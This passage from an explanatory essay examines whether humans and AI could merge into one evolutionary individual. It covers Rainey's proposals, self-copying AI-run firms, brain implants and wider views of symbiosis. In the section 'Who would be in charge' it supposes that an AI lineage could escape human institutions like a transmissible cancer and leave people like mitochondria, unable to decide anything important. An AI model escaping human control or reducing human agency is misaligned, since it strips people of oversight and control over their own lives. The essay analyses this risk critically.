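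Cattle are a harder case for Rainey, because they reproduce, respond to people and pass from parents to children. Some families and their herds have had thousands of years to merge, and they did change each other. But farmers also sold, swapped and stole cattle, so a good animal's descendants could end up with anyone. Rainey makes a similar point about the microbes in our bodies. People and their microbes would evolve as units if people got microbes only from their mothers, but they also pick them up elsewhere.

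If a company updates every household's AI to the same new model each spring, the AI a child inherits from her parents won't differ much from the neighbours'. She might keep her parents' stored conversations and settings, but the model, which determines most of the AI's behaviour, would come from the company. To keep passing down their own AI, families would have to refuse better models from outside, and few would.

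It would also take a very long time. Suppose that 1 per cent of families have a version of an inherited AI that leads them to raise 10 per cent more children than other families, which is a large advantage. The ratio of these families to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so they would make up half of all families after about 48 generations. At 27 years a generation, that is about 1,300 years, whereas companies now replace their leading models within months.

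People could speed this up by copying the AI of families that do well. But the AI would then spread from neighbour to neighbour, and its success would no longer depend on any family's children. The faster a useful AI spreads this way, the less its success depends on how well the people who first had it do.

Rainey's claim in 2023 that such transitions were "imminently realizable" is therefore too strong, unless he means only that a government could soon pass the law. Biologists disagree even about whether people have already gone through such a transition. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, an introduction to a collection of papers, describes one proposal that bands of people and their cultures became higher-level units more than 500,000 years ago, and another that whole societies are gradually turning into organisms now. It also raises the problem of how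 to assess a guess about a higher-level being that doesn't exist yet or is only beginning to emerge.

### Firms that have offspring

Businesses turn over faster than human generations. Rainey notes in his 2026 paper that firms vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. He suggests that AI could change this. If an AI system held all of a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions, the owners could copy the system to a new place and recruit new people there. The new firm would resemble the old one, and competition would favour the firms that produced the most successful copies.

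Suppose an AI system runs a dental clinic. It books patients, orders supplies, and hires and trains the staff. The owner installs a copy in another town, and within a month a second clinic is running the same way, although none of its staff have met anyone from the first. Clinics whose systems make expansion easy would become common, whether or not they were pleasant places to work. Rainey expects such firms to hire, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

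Fast-food chains have done something similar for decades with manuals and training courses. Copying a program would be more accurate, because a manager can ignore or misread a manual, while a copied program carries the same instructions everywhere. This makes reproducing firms the most believable part of Rainey's argument. They need no new law, and their generations could last months.

But this would be a strange merger. A dividing cell passes both partners on to its daughter cells, whereas copying the clinic copies only the AI, and the new clinic hires people who live nearby. The dentist's children inherit nothing from the arrangement. People would be necessary to such a firm as food is to an animal, and if robots could do the dentistry, the firm could go on reproducing without them.

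### Who would be in charge

Something that starts as part of an organism can later separate from it. Dogs can catch a cancer from each other when they mate, because the tumour cells pass from one animal to the next. These tumours all descend from the cells of one dog that died thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils spread a similar cancer by biting, and several more spread among clams and their relatives. Rainey describes these cancers as lineages that escaped the controls of the body they came from and now evolve separately.

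An AI lineage could escape from human institutions in the same way and, like a tumour, it wouldn't need a plan. The Tasmanian devils' cancer also shows that being needed gives a host little protection. The cancer can't live without devils, yet it has killed most of them in many areas.

Escape is not inevitable. In bacterial experiments that Rainey discusses, mutant cells that exploited a simple group could, under the right conditions, become the group's way of reproducing. The conditions in which a breakaway lineage grows determine whether it becomes a disease or a reproductive system, and people still set most of those conditions for AI.

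A partner in a lasting symbiosis may lose its independence. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which the cell needs but which has little control over what the cell does. Rainey warns that people could become to AI what mitochondria are to the nucleus. Having created AI wouldn't protect people from this, because selection on the pair would favour whatever arrangement reproduced best.

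The analogy with mitochondria doesn't show how likely that is, but it does show that an indispensable partner can be in a weak position. Mitochondria have been indispensable for well over a billion years, and by number of copies they are among the most successful bacteria that ever lived. Yet their bond with the cell has lasted because they lost the ability to leave. A permanent bond with AI could likewise leave people numerous, necessary and unable to decide anything important.

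The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology quotes Hochberg as saying that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many great transitions in evolution involved a loss of autonomy and produced more complex and stable forms of life. They did, but the stability belonged to the whole, and people, unlike mitochondria, can suffer from losing control over their lives. Rainey was more alarmed by the possibility that people might evolve into something like a termite colony with a single breeding queen, which he called "truly horrific when viewed from the stance of currently extant humans".

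According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg hope that studying past evolutionary transitions will help people steer this one towards cooperation and preserve human agency. Those aims conflict. Rainey writes that in every known transition, the parts that combined lost autonomy. People who want to keep control over their lives therefore have a reason to prevent a full merger and settle for a partnership they can leave.

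### More hopeful accounts of symbiosis

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, thinks life normally becomes more complex through mergers. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he describes people and their technology as having begun to merge long ago, and AI as a continuation of the collective intelligence they already form. On this view, asking whether AI will defeat us makes little sense, because people are part of it.

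He supports the general idea with an experiment on a large population of short, random computer programs. The computer repeatedly joined two of them, ran them as a single program that could rewrite itself, and then separated the two halves. In many runs, programs that copied themselves eventually appeared and took over, although nobody had written them or rewarded copying. This is good evidence that replication can arise from random interaction, but weak evidence about people and AI. Every program in the experiment was made of the same code and could be copied in the same way, while a person and a language model have almost nothing in common that could replicate together.

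The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles calls our relationship with computers technosymbiosis. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), she argues that cognition extends beyond humans to bacteria, plants and computers, and that people should stop thinking of themselves as separate from and superior to everything else that processes information. Her account doesn't require people and AI to reproduce together, so the objections to Rainey's routes don't apply to it. The relationship she describes is closer to symbiosis in de Bary's broad sense.

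These writers and Rainey disagree about how much follows from mutual dependence. Agüera y Arcas is right that people and machines already depend on each other. But wheat and people have depended on each other for thousands of years, and they still reproduce separately, and a farmer can switch to rice. Partners that can still separate may come into conflict, so it still makes sense to ask who wins. But the ability to separate also keeps people from ending up like mitochondria, which can no longer live outside the cell.

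### Merging through brain implants

Some people hope to keep up with AI by connecting it to their brains. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has described its long-term aim as a symbiosis with AI. The company said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. The participants have severe paralysis or similar conditions and mostly use their implants to control computers by thinking about moving.

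Brain implants for restoring speech have improved quickly. In 2025 Maitreyee Wairagkar and her colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man who could barely speak because of a disease of the nerves that control movement. Electrodes in his brain picked up signals as he tried to talk, and a computer turned them into a voice about a fortieth of a second later. Listeners understood nearly 60 per cent of the words, compared with 4 per cent when he spoke without it.

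That year, Erin Kunz and her colleagues at Stanford University decoded sentences that people only imagined saying. In tests with four people who had severe difficulty speaking, their system was up to 74 per cent accurate with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. It sometimes picked up inner speech that the person had not meant to share, so the researchers also tested a password that the user had to think of before decoding would start.

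All these devices carry out their users' intentions, which makes them extensions in Brey's sense. They mainly help people who can think much faster than their damaged bodies can act. When a healthy person works with a very capable AI, the delay may come from her own thinking, as it did in the 15 per cent of his time that Licklider could not hand over to a computer. A faster connection would bring her the AI's answers sooner but would not help her think of anything to add.

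An implant also does not create joint heredity. Even people who would die without their pacemakers have children who are born without one. The same would be true of two parents with brain implants, however advanced. If a mother stored her AI's memories on an old tablet and left it to her daughter, that would come closer to meeting Rainey's conditions, even if the daughter used it only once a week.

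In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, the linguist Shi (2026) distinguishes thinking as an integrated system from being a unit of selection. A person and an AI could together do the first without being the second, or the reverse. Shi would count the two as a single thinker only if they kept shared memories of events over time, each could revise the other's, and the person's own goals and standards still governed the result. Someone could depend completely on a navigation app without meeting any of these conditions. Shi finds that AI already supports people's thinking in many ways, but that nobody has demonstrated this strongest kind of integration.

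People who merge with a machine in this way may also come to depend on the company that makes it. Second Sight, an American firm, made retinal implants that gave more than 350 blind people limited sight. After running into financial trouble, the company stopped supporting the implants, and some users were left with a device in their eye that no one could repair.
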